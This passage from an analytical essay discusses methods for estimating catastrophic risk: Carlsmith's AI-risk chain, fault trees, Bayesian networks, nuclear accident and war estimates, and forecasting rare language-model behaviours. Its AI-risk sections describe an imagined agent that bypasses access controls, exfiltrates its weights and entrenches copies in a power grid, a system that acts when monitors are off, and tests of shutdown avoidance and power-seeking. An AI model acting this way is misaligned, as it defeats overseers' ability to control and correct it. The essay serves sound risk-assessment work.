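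Carlsmith's reasons for each figure are more informative than the total. He gave the third premise only 40 per cent, partly because a system needs to be safe only in the situations it actually meets, not in every imaginable one, and partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems. He also thought that a trillion dollars of damage, the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, was a long way from permanent disempowerment. Serious incidents could lead to recalls, new laws or international bans, much as nuclear accidents helped to reduce the use of nuclear power.

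In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. This is a smaller change of mind than it looks, because raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15 per cent of its value, for example from 65 to 75 per cent, doubles the product. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. Even his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

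### What a long chain does to an estimate

Any product of six uncertain numbers behaves like this. If every step has the same probability, the results are:

0.9⁶ = 53 per cent

0.8⁶ = 26 per cent

0.6⁶ = 5 per cent

Someone might describe both 0.6 and 0.8 as "likely", but using 0.8 instead of 0.6 at every step makes the final probability more than five times as high.

Some critics think that multiplying probabilities along a long chain of premises produces estimates that are too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, calls this mistake the multiple stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the final estimate a little further. They also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true. Carlsmith's fifth premise, for example, applies to a world in which AI systems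 have already done a trillion dollars of damage, even though everybody had reasons to prevent it. People in that world would evidently be bad at controlling AI, so a forecaster who pictures today's world will be too optimistic about their chances of recovering. The multiplication is valid, since the probability of A and B is exactly the probability of A times the probability of B given A, but the forecaster has underestimated the probability of B given A.

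To check for this, Carlsmith shortened the argument to three premises, gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again arrived at about 5 per cent. He acknowledged that this was a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

A chain also leaves out other routes to the same disaster, which again makes the total too low. Someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release one by accident. Carlsmith therefore treated his figure as a lower bound and thought such cases might add a percentage point or two. Many such routes would add far more. If there were five independent routes, each with a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent.

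Using too few steps can cause the opposite error. "AI disempowers humanity" sounds like a single event, and someone who estimates its probability directly may forget how many things have to happen first. Carlsmith pointed out that a bias in one method does not make another method better, and that some outcomes require many things to go wrong.

Much of this dispute is about whether Barrett and Baum's gate is an AND or an OR, which they left open. If any one of six barriers can prevent a disaster (an AND gate), all six must fail for it to happen, and each added barrier makes it less likely. But if keeping control requires six things to go right (an OR gate), and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of going right, people lose control 47 per cent of the time. Both sides could therefore agree on how reliable each barrier is and still disagree widely about the risk.

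### From 18.7 to 1.6 per cent

In the contest essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Bates argued that the usual way of multiplying such estimates hides how uncertain they are. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to assume that somebody would invent artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level ability at most tasks) and to give their probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7 per cent chance that a system out of human control would cause a catastrophe. When Bates asked for that probability directly, the average answer was 23.2 per cent.

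Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the puzzle of why nobody has found alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplies the six answers together, and repeats this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3 per cent, while about one in twenty was 50 per cent or more. Low results are common because a single low answer makes the whole product small, and the other answers cannot raise it since no probability is greater than 1.

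The headline figure of 1.6 per cent is the geometric mean of these 5,000 products, which is the 5,000th root of all of them multiplied together. Their ordinary average must be close to 18.7 per cent, the product of the average answers, because the computer picks the answer to each step independently. The difference between the two figures therefore comes from the choice of average.

The ordinary average gives the correct probability of a single event. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and that the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent if it is easy and 40 per cent if it is hard. The chance of catastrophe is half of 0.1 per cent plus half of 40 per cent, or about 20 per cent. The geometric mean is √(0.001 × 0.4), or only 2 per cent, and anyone who bet at odds based on it would expect to lose money. The Reactor Safety Study also used a geometric mean, which made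 control-rod failure look far too unlikely.

Bates conceded that the choice of average was debatable, and cared more about the spread. If the risk is probably either very low or very high, it makes sense to find out which before spending trillions of dollars on protection. This is good advice whether or not the 1.6 per cent figure is right.

Bates also acknowledged that the method fails when the steps are correlated. Suppose one respondent answers 0.9 at every step and another answers 0.3. Their individual totals are 53 per cent and 0.07 per cent, which average 27 per cent. If we average their answers first, we get 0.6 at every step and a total of 5 per cent. Picking each answer separately has the same effect, because it combines the pessimist's view of one step with the optimist's view of the next, a set of beliefs that nobody holds.

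### Reactor methods adapted to AI

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment tried to apply more of the reactor engineers' procedure to AI. They built a workbook that an assessor can use to produce a table of estimated risks for a particular AI system.

The assessor begins with the system's characteristics so that the search for hazards is not limited to well-known ones. These characteristics fall into four groups: what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. The assessor imagines each characteristic at its highest plausible level while the others stay fixed, and asks what new harm becomes possible. She then looks for pairs of characteristics that are dangerous only in combination. She considers the harm a system could cause by making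 errors and by succeeding at something nobody wanted.

Next she traces pathways from these hazards to harm. She works forwards, as in an event tree, by asking what each hazard could lead to, and backwards, as in a fault tree, by starting with a harm and asking what would have had to happen first. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a malicious document that corrupts the information an AI agent relies on and causes it to send private data to a stranger.

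A loss-of-control pathway can go through the same steps. Take an imaginary company that uses an AI agent to run its software experiments:

- **Characteristics:** the agent can plan far ahead, knows a good deal about computer security, and has an account on the servers that store its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.
- **First hazard:** it bypasses the access controls on those servers.
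- **Intermediate steps:** it copies its weights to rented computers elsewhere, and the automatic alerts miss the transfer. The copies earn money and rent more computers.
- **How the harm grows:** every copy can make further copies.
- **Final hazard:** some copies establish themselves in systems that people cannot easily switch off, such as the controls of a power grid.
- **Harm:** the company can shut down the original, but removing the copies would mean shutting down services that society depends on.

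Working backwards from the outcome adds causes to this list that an assessor who started only from the agent's abilities might miss. Copies that nobody can remove must be running on computers outside the company's reach, so someone or something must have copied the weights off the company's computers. It could have been the agent, a thief or a disloyal employee.

Finally, the assessor estimates how likely and how severe each outcome is. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands, typically orders of magnitude, because they think that nobody has the data for exact probabilities. The assessor also has to write down her evidence and assumptions. For the imaginary company, she might put the chance that the agent bypasses the controls in a given year at 1 to 10 per cent. If it does, she might give a 10 to 100 per cent chance that the copies escape notice, and then a 1 to 10 per cent chance that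 they become impossible to remove. Multiplying the lowest values and then the highest gives:

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000

0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 1 in 100

Because each of the three bands spans a factor of ten, the resulting range spans a factor of 1,000. The estimate could still settle some decisions. If the company accepted no more than a 1 in a million chance, the pathway would exceed that limit even at the bottom of the range. The estimate would not help much if the limit were 1 in 1,000.

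Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their bands also show uncertainty more openly than the Reactor Safety Study's factor of five. But an assessor still has to choose the bands, and if the choice is wrong, the true value can fall outside even a wide one.

### Scenarios and Bayesian networks

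SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has developed a more quantitative method. Its researchers start with a scenario, such as a criminal group attacking a company's computers, and estimate how often people attempt it, how often each step succeeds, and how much damage results. They take a baseline from past attacks and ask experts how far AI would raise each number. For example, 100 attempts a year with a 5 per cent success rate and 2 million dollars of damage per success would cost 10 million dollars a year. If AI raised the success rate to 8 per cent, the cost would be 16 million, and the extra 6 million would be the risk added by AI. To account for uncertainty, the researchers replace each number with a range of values and run the calculation many times with random draws.

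There is no record of past cases of loss of control from which to take a baseline. Jackson and colleagues, in their account of a workshop with 22 experts, point out that there is also no standard catalogue of steps like the one security experts use for cyberattacks. They compare SaferAI's scenarios with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which arrows show how one event changes the probability of another. Some of these researchers had proposed using such networks to decide when the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks crosses a limit.

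The main advantage of a network is that it can show why safeguards fail together. Suppose a company relies on three safeguards. Each fails 1 time in 100 when the AI system is honest, but 1 time in 2 when the system is trying to deceive its supervisors. The company thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that it is deceptive. Overall, then, each safeguard fails about 2 per cent of the time, and someone who treated the three as independent would multiply:

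0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008, or 1 in 125,000

A network contains a box for "the system is deceptive", with an arrow to each safeguard, and so keeps the two cases apart:

(0.98 × 0.01³) + (0.02 × 0.5³) ≈ 0.0025, or 1 in 400

The risk is about 300 times higher than the product of the safeguards' individual failure probabilities, and almost all of it comes from the 2 per cent chance of deception. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness, like another pump from the same faulty batch, would only halve the risk.

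A network soon requires too many probabilities to estimate easily. An event with ten possible causes, each present or absent, needs a probability for each of the 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly show a system adapting to a safeguard and its supervisors changing the safeguard in response. Most existing risk models avoid specifying how events depend on each other by assuming they are independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. Even a model with six steps has 15 pairs of steps that might be related.

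Probability estimates may also be unsuitable for the worst outcomes. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, found that the nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries all combine probabilities with firm guarantees against events they consider unacceptable. AI developers cannot yet offer such guarantees, because they produce their systems by automated optimisation instead of specifying how each part should behave. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems.

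### A system that responds to its safeguards

Barrett and Baum held that analyzing a superintelligence catastrophe is "not fundamentally different" from analyzing other technological disasters, since all of them involve people, machines and chains of events. Carlsmith saw a difference in that a power-seeking system would be trying to defeat the people containing it, whereas radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but is not "trying" to spread.

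Reactor analysts could count how often each part failed, but a neural network does not divide into separate parts with known jobs, as Wisakanto and colleagues explain, and retraining can change its behaviour from one version to the next. A company can count how often an external safeguard, such as a monitoring program, misses something, but the safeguard's record against one model may be a poor guide to how well it will work against a more capable one.

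Deliberate actions also differ from random faults in their timing. If a monitor is out of action 1 per cent of the time, a random fault has a 1 per cent chance of occurring while nobody is watching. A system that could tell when the monitor was off, and had no need to act sooner, would wait until then. The 1 per cent would be almost irrelevant, and the analyst would need to know whether the system could tell when the monitor was off. Carlsmith thinks that a system with long-term aims might behave well for years after its release, until open defiance was worth the risk.

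For a related reason, incomplete lists do more harm in models of AI risk than in models of reactor accidents. Leaving an accident off the list doesn't make a reactor more likely to have it, but a capable system looking for a way out might find one that its supervisors left unguarded because it wasn't on their list. Blocking one way out also helps less than preventing one kind of random fault, if the system can simply use another.

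Risk models can still be useful against an intelligent opponent. Security analysts have long modelled burglars, hackers and terrorists, who also choose when to attack and look for weak points. A system might also respond to a safeguard by giving up, which is why Barrett and Baum included deterrence in their tree. So they were right that a tree can help people list the ways control might fail. Multiplying the probabilities in the tree is harder to defend, because they depend on what the system wants and what it knows about its safeguards. Security analysts can study past attacks by people about as clever as themselves, but nobody can yet study past attacks by a superintelligence.

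### How to check the models

The obvious way to test a risk model is to compare its estimates with what happens, as people eventually could with reactors. But a model of how control over AI could be lost is meant to help prevent the events that would test it. The workshop did not settle what standard of proof would be good enough without those events.

Jackson and colleagues suggest some partial checks. A modeller can vary each input to see which ones change the answer, as Carlsmith did when he got a range of 1 to 40 per cent. This shows where better evidence would matter most, though a stable answer may still be wrong. Experiments can also test single steps. For the imaginary company, researchers could give an agent access to worthless copies of model weights and count how often the alerts miss a transfer. They should write down their estimate beforehand, so that the result can prove it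 wrong.

Several groups could also build different models and compare them. If the models give different totals but all show that the same safeguard would help most, the company can prioritize that safeguard. This agreement is weaker evidence if all the models omit the same thing, and omissions are likely. Many workshop participants' concerns also suggested that models covering only some of the scenarios give lower bounds on the risk. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe enough.

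Some modellers have tried using language models in place of scarce human experts. This costs little and sometimes gives answers similar to theirs, but it relies on AI systems to judge how dangerous AI systems are. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable systems might give biased answers if they understood the purpose of the questions.

Modellers generally reply to their critics that people will make decisions about AI anyway, and that a structured estimate is better than an unstructured one. Carlsmith preferred rough numbers to phrases such as "significant risk" because numbers make disagreements easier to discuss. Barrett and Baum thought that deep uncertainty was a reason to quantify carefully.

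Nobody has shown that dividing the risk into steps makes the totals more accurate, but it does help to locate disagreements. In the survey by Bates, the 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert gave a total of 29.6 per cent, compared with 18.7 per cent for the whole group. Their answers were similar to the whole group's at most steps. The largest gap was over whether a misbehaving system would go on to disempower humanity, which the self-described experts put at 76 per cent and the whole group at 57 per cent. Bates attributed almost all of the difference in the totals to this step. By the survey's own averages it accounts for a little over half, since changing that one answer raises 18.7 per cent to 24.9. Even so, researchers can see from this gap that they should study whether people could contain such a system, which they could not have learned from the two totals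 alone.

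## Estimating nuclear war and weapon accidents from a record without catastrophe

Cold War analysts tried to estimate the probability of two disasters that had never happened: an accidental nuclear explosion and a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states. They had more evidence than anyone has about superintelligence, because air forces had handled nuclear weapons for years, sometimes dropping them by mistake, and governments had come through crises that could have ended in war.

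One of the earliest studies was Fred Iklé's *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958), written at RAND, a research organisation that then worked mainly for the US Air Force. Iklé proposed putting locks on the weapons and adding sensors to keep them from firing outside an authorised use. He had little trust in numerical estimates. No nuclear weapon had yet gone off by accident, but the Air Force was acquiring many more of them and keeping them readier for use, so the past was a poor guide. Even 10,000 flights with a bomb on board and no explosion would be compatible with a risk high enough to cause about 15 explosions in the next 50,000 flights. Unauthorised explosions are even harder to quantify, because tests of switches and batteries cannot measure how often somebody with access to a bomb will try to set it off.

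Senior officers were more confident. The National Security Archive's declassified collection *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) includes a 1958 paper in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk a "negligible factor", partly because a bomb needed four separate control mechanisms to detonate. Later that year an officer told President Eisenhower that, with proper controls, the probability "approaches zero".

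### Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina. The break-up pulled out safety pins and started both bombs on the sequence that leads to detonation. One bomb's parachute opened and its trigger mechanisms engaged, but its arming switch was still set to "safe". That bomb landed almost intact.

Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designed the bombs' electrical systems, later reviewed the accident. The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) describes his findings. Of the bomb's four safety mechanisms, one did not work in the air and the break-up had disabled two others, which left only the switch. To see what this does to a calculation, suppose that each mechanism fails 1 time in 100:

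If all four are independent: 0.01⁴ = 1 in 100 million

If the accident removes three of them: 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.01 = 1 in 100

Jones noted that a B-52 breaking up in flight was likely to release its bombs in "a near normal fashion". The accident therefore resembled a deliberate drop, in which the mechanisms were designed to let the bomb arm itself. The crash was a common cause of failure, like the flood at Fukushima.

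The second bomb fell without a parachute. The impact turned its switch to "armed", but the bomb was not close to exploding, because the impact also broke the switch's contacts and a high-voltage battery that the bomb needed had never started. Still, the crash had turned the same kind of switch that was the only safeguard left on the first bomb.

### What the 1968 limits measured

In the 1960s, a typical requirement for a new warhead was that the probability of accidental detonation through component failure must not exceed 1 in a million. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history by a former Sandia safety manager, explains that this requirement was flawed because nobody had specified whether the limit applied to one weapon, one year or the whole stockpile.

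Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon committee that dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission, saw the political danger. If the limit applied to each weapon, and the country had about 10,000 of them, the national risk was:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁴ = 10⁻², or 1 in 100

No official could defend that. Sandia's engineers turned out to have meant 1 in a million per weapon in an accident, so Walske suggested separate limits for accidents and for everyday conditions. In March 1968 he issued these standards, now known as the Walske criteria:

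| Situation | Highest allowed probability of a premature nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation | 1 in a billion per weapon over its lifetime |
| Accident or other abnormal conditions | 1 in a million per weapon per accident or exposure |
| Missile warhead after launch, before the final arming signal | 1 in 10,000 |

The first limit gives a probability of 10⁻⁹ × 10⁴, or 1 in 100,000, for the whole stockpile over the weapons' lifetimes. Stevens thought this was probably acceptable. But accidents could easily add more. If a hundred weapons went through accidents and each just met the second limit, they would add 1 in 10,000.

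The limits for weapons before launch cover only malfunctions in the weapon's own components when it receives no signals except specified ones, such as monitoring signals. They do not cover a person deliberately arming a bomb, which was half of Iklé's subject. Later accounts have also changed the units. The National Security Archive describes the standard as an annual risk of 1 in a million for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more, a measure that Walske's letter does not use.

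Nobody could confirm such figures by counting, since checking the accident limit alone would have required 3 million accidents without a detonation. Engineers had to rely on analysis, which Stevens came to distrust. Around 1970 he and a colleague at Sandia's other site agreed not to assign probabilities in their safety analyses. He wrote that military contractors' "miniscule and unsupportable" values were a prime reason to seek a new kind of design. Sandia developed switches that responded only to a particular train of pulses, which stray current was very unlikely to imitate, whereas older switches had responded to a simple 28-volt supply.

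In the mid-1970s a formal review of the stockpile found that nobody could predict the probability of a nuclear detonation in some kinds of accident, or even show by analysis how unsafe a weapon was. Senior officials decided that gradual improvement was enough, since no weapon had detonated by accident. Iklé had warned against this inference, and experts at Sandia found it disturbing. In 1990 a panel of three physicists advising Congress reported that new computer models had raised the estimated risk of accidental detonation for some warheads, although the weapons had not changed and still had no accidental detonations on record.

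### From near-crises to a probability of war

A nuclear war has no components to test, so analysts have looked for earlier steps that occurred often enough to count. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known for his work on cryptography, did this for a war beginning with a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962. Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, divided the path to war into four steps. In the first 50 years of nuclear deterrence he found three events that could have set off such a crisis, or 6 per cent a year. One of the three did. He put the chance that a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 per cent, after studying the events of 1962 and what the participants said about them, and used the same range for the chance that this would grow into a full-scale war:

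0.06 × 1/3 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.0002 to 0.005

This is 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year. Hellman called it a lower bound because it leaves out every other way a war might start. The method does leave those out, but the estimate could still be too high if its inputs are too high. The first two steps amount to one crisis in 50 years, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for a rate based on one event runs from about once in 2,000 years to once in 9. The probabilities for the last two steps are judgements about events that have never happened.

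Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, who later drew the fault tree for a superintelligence catastrophe, modelled a different route with Kelly Hostetler. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated how often the United States or Russia might mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch its missiles in response. They combined a fault tree with a Poisson process, in which false alarms arrive at random at some average rate. If serious false alarms occur r times a year, and each leads to a launch with probability q, then:

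P(war in a year) = 1 − e^(−rq)

The value of q should be higher during a crisis, when leaders already half expect an attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is one serious false alarm every five years, that leaders would respond to 1 in 1,000 of them in calm times and 1 in 10 in a crisis, and that crises take up 2 per cent of the time. Then q is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.1, or about 0.003, and the risk of war is about 0.06 per cent a year. Crises account for two thirds of that risk, so on these figures avoiding crises entirely would reduce it more than halving the number of false alarms would.

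The estimates by Barrett and colleagues ranged from about 0.02 to 7 per cent a year, a factor of 350. Such a wide range is reasonable because, as they note in their appendix, the public knows little about past false alarms, even for the United States. The absence of a war casts doubt on the top of the range. They assumed that both countries' warning systems had worked in much the same way since about 1975, and at 7 per cent a year, the chance of getting from then to 2026 without a war would be about 1 in 40.

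Hellman had urged leading scientific bodies to study the risk of nuclear war, and Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory that works for the US government, credits him with prompting the study that Congress later required. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), reviews the methods but doesn't estimate a probability. Its history of the subject mostly covers quantities other than the probability of war. Since the 1950s analysts have calculated how many weapons would survive a surprise attack, but they have relied on war games and expert judgement to assess how a crisis might escalate. When NATO decided in 1979 to station new missiles in Europe, analysts studied the missiles' capabilities, but the committee knew of no assessment of how they would affect the risk of war. Few studies had looked closely at whether a weapon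 accident during a crisis could start a war. RAND had also found no sign that the United States consistently used any method to assess the risk of inadvertent war.

### Seventy-seven years without a nuclear war

A simpler approach ignores the steps and counts the years. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, so by 2026 there had been 77 years in which two nuclear states could have fought a nuclear war and did not. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the annual risk of 3/77, or about 4 per cent. Different risks make the record more or less surprising:

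| Annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 4% | 4% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 93% |

The record is strong evidence against the first row, and Hellman has argued that 10 per cent a year is almost surely too high. The record hardly helps to choose between the last two rows, because a clean record is only twice as likely at 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent. Someone who firmly favoured either rate beforehand should still do so. The difference matters for policy, however. James Schlesinger, a former US defence secretary, thought the country would depend on nuclear deterrence "more or less in perpetuity". The cumulative chance of a war passes one half in 69 years at 1 per cent a year, and in almost 700 years at 0.1 per cent.

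The risk also varies from year to year. Few people would give 1962 the same risk as 1995, so the limit of 4 per cent is at best an average over calm and dangerous periods. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), Hellman compared the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chambered revolver, that is a rise from about 1 per cent a year to 17 per cent. The next three years passed without a nuclear war, but even at 17 per cent a year, the chance of that was 58 per cent.

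### How near the near misses were

Near misses can add information where the catastrophe itself has never happened, because they are more frequent. In principle:

annual risk = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

Historians can count near misses, but only late and incompletely. Jones's memorandum on Goldsboro did not reach the public until 2013. People who collect AI incidents similarly depend on what companies disclose. Bennett's chapter on nuclear risk, *Historical Case Study*, lists thirteen close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation, and twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously contemplated using them or might have considered it.

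Analysts disagree about the second factor because every near miss ended without a catastrophe. The thirteen close calls still limit how high the chance of a detonation in each could have been. If that chance had been 1 in 2, the probability of all thirteen ending without a detonation would have been 1 in 8,192. If it had been 1 in 10, the probability would have been 25 per cent. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is about 1 in 5, which rules out the most alarming estimates but leaves everything from there down to 1 in a million.

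Robert McNamara, the defence secretary at the time, later said of the Goldsboro accident that the country had escaped "by the slightest margin of chance". His view seems closer to the truth for this accident, because the same type of switch had failed in other incidents and the crash turned the one on the second bomb. An engineer might still answer that the switch on the first bomb did exactly what its designers intended, and that a system with four safeguards is supposed to survive the loss of three.

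False alarms are harder to judge. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, they might have passed the warning on to leaders who feared one, or they might have waited for ground radar, which would have shown nothing. The probability of war depends on what several people would have done after a report that Petrov never made. There is similar disagreement about the Cuban crisis. Johns Hopkins APL's *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* finds many points at which it could have escalated, through incomplete information, subordinates acting inappropriately or missteps, but treats it as arguable whether these were close calls from which one can infer a risk.

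A rising number of near misses can therefore support opposite conclusions. It may mean that initial faults are becoming more common, which increases the risk unless safeguards also improve, or that people are reporting faults they used to hide. An analyst has to find out which safeguards remained in each incident, as Jones did, before the count is of much use.

### Survivorship

A record without catastrophe has another weakness as evidence when the catastrophe would kill the people who keep the records. If everyone had died in 1962, nobody would be alive to count the years since, so anyone who looks back will find that humanity survived, whether the risk was high or low.

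For weapon accidents this hardly matters. If the bomb at Goldsboro had exploded, nearly everyone in the world would have lived to add it to the statistics. A nuclear war falls somewhere in between. Suppose that the annual risk was 4 per cent and that a war would have left a tenth as many people to look back in 2026. There was a 4.3 per cent chance of no war, so the share of all possible observers who would find a clean record is:

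0.043 / (0.043 + 0.957 × 0.1) = 0.31

An outcome that seemed to have only a 1-in-23 chance becomes unsurprising, and the limit from the rule of three is no longer reliable. This way of counting people who might have existed is controversial, but without some correction of this kind, the method is equally reassuring no matter how deadly the event would be.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, studied natural events that could destroy or sterilise a planet, and looked for evidence that does not depend on our own survival. For most of these events, they could use observations of other planets and stars. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old. Such evidence is not available for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light,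 so nobody could see it coming or observe the places it had destroyed.

For vacuum decay they used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes strike at random, once in every τ years on average, the chance that a region of space lasts for a time t is:

P(survival) = e^(−t/τ)

If τ were 1 billion years, a region would be about 55 times less likely to last 9 billion years than 5 billion. Nearly all observers would then live on planets that formed early, and it would be very unusual for us to live on one that formed as late as the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this formula with an estimate of when habitable planets formed. They concluded, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that such catastrophes strike a given planet no more than about once in a billion years.

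From this they derived the limit for particle colliders. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions, and an earlier safety study suggested that these would trigger a disaster at least a thousand times as often as a collider would. Dividing the rate of one in a billion years by a thousand gives the limit of 10⁻¹² a year.

The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. An asteroid can only destroy a planet that already exists, so frequent strikes would not make late planets rarer than early ones, and we cannot infer their frequency from the Earth's formation date. He is right about asteroids, but his objection is much weaker for vacuum decay, which would also destroy the places where later planets could form. The fuller version of the paper needs the formation date only for that case. Kent's other criticism is more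 damaging to the collider figure. Under the safety study's most cautious assumptions, the factor of a thousand falls to ten, and nobody had shown that the probability of those assumptions being true was small compared with 10⁻¹².

Tegmark and Bostrom state that their limits do not in general apply to disasters that become possible only with new technology, such as nuclear annihilation. The collider was an exception because the same kind of collisions had occurred in nature for billions of years. Hydrogen bombs and AI systems do not occur in nature, so the survival of old stars and neighbouring planets is not evidence that they are safe. The Earth's formation date cannot be used to limit these risks either, because it was fixed long before anyone could build such things. Tegmark and Bostrom's list of natural dangers includes a hostile race of robots spreading through space, but not one built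 on Earth.

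## What tests and incidents of present AI systems can show

Developers test each new AI model thousands of times before release and keep records of what it does, so present AI systems, unlike nuclear war or superintelligence, provide many failures to count. It is much harder to estimate the probability of a rarer and larger failure from those counts. Software engineers studied part of this problem in the early 1990s, when computers were taking over control of aircraft, trains and industrial plants.

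### One failure in a billion hours

A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why the limit is so low. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

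Testing cannot realistically show that a program meets this requirement, because by the rule of three it would take 3 billion hours of running without a failure. Running day and night, one copy would need about 342,000 years to reach that total, and 10,000 copies would need about 34 years.

Littlewood and Strigini got a similar answer by starting from complete ignorance of the failure rate and updating on the test results. After t₀ hours without a failure, they showed:

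P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, but only a 1 in a million chance of running a further billion. To give it an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, testers must already have observed a billion. An engineer could start with more confidence in the program, but then most of her final confidence would come from that initial belief and very little from the test.

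*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considered a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. A single copy of a program that just met this target would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. Fixing bugs during testing did not make the test time practical. In one experimental program, six fixes reduced the failure rate to less than 1 in 1,000 inputs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

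Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than they run. Language models partly fit this exception because a company can run many copies at once, and a million copies would accumulate a billion hours in six weeks. Time is a smaller obstacle for AI than for a flight computer, but somebody still has to judge whether each output was a failure, and the tests have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. An engineer can load a beam with twice its normal weight and infer that it is safe in service, but software has no such margin because its failures depend on particular combinations of events, rather than on the amount of some measurable stress.

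### Behaviour too rare to sample

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate the probability of behaviour that never appears in an ordinary test. Most of its authors were at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The method extrapolates from the prompts in a small sample that are most likely to produce the behaviour. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so each prompt has its own probability of producing a given behaviour. Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of prompts will usually include some with even higher ones.

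Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to follow a simple law:

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

They fitted C and k to the ten worst prompts in the sample. Suppose, for illustration, that the worst prompt in 100 produces the behaviour 1 time in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 does so 1 time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). With ten times as many prompts, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, the worst prompt in 100,000 will produce the behaviour about 1 time in 60. Yet a test with one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have found nothing.

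Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. Of the forecasts, 72 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

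Jones and colleagues also studied choices more closely related to a loss of control, such as seeking power, avoiding shutdown and moving a model's weights elsewhere. In these tests, they varied the standing instructions that developers give a model and had the model choose between two answers to a written question. When no instruction in the sample had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by 0.14 on average. The researchers acknowledged that multiple-choice answers might not reflect what a model does in more open-ended situations.

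The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. This may be reasonable for a service whose customers ask much the same things every month, but it fails if attackers adapt to the model or people find new uses for it. The experiments also extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, while companies handle billions of queries a day. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extrapolating over six, and nobody has checked whether the law holds that far.

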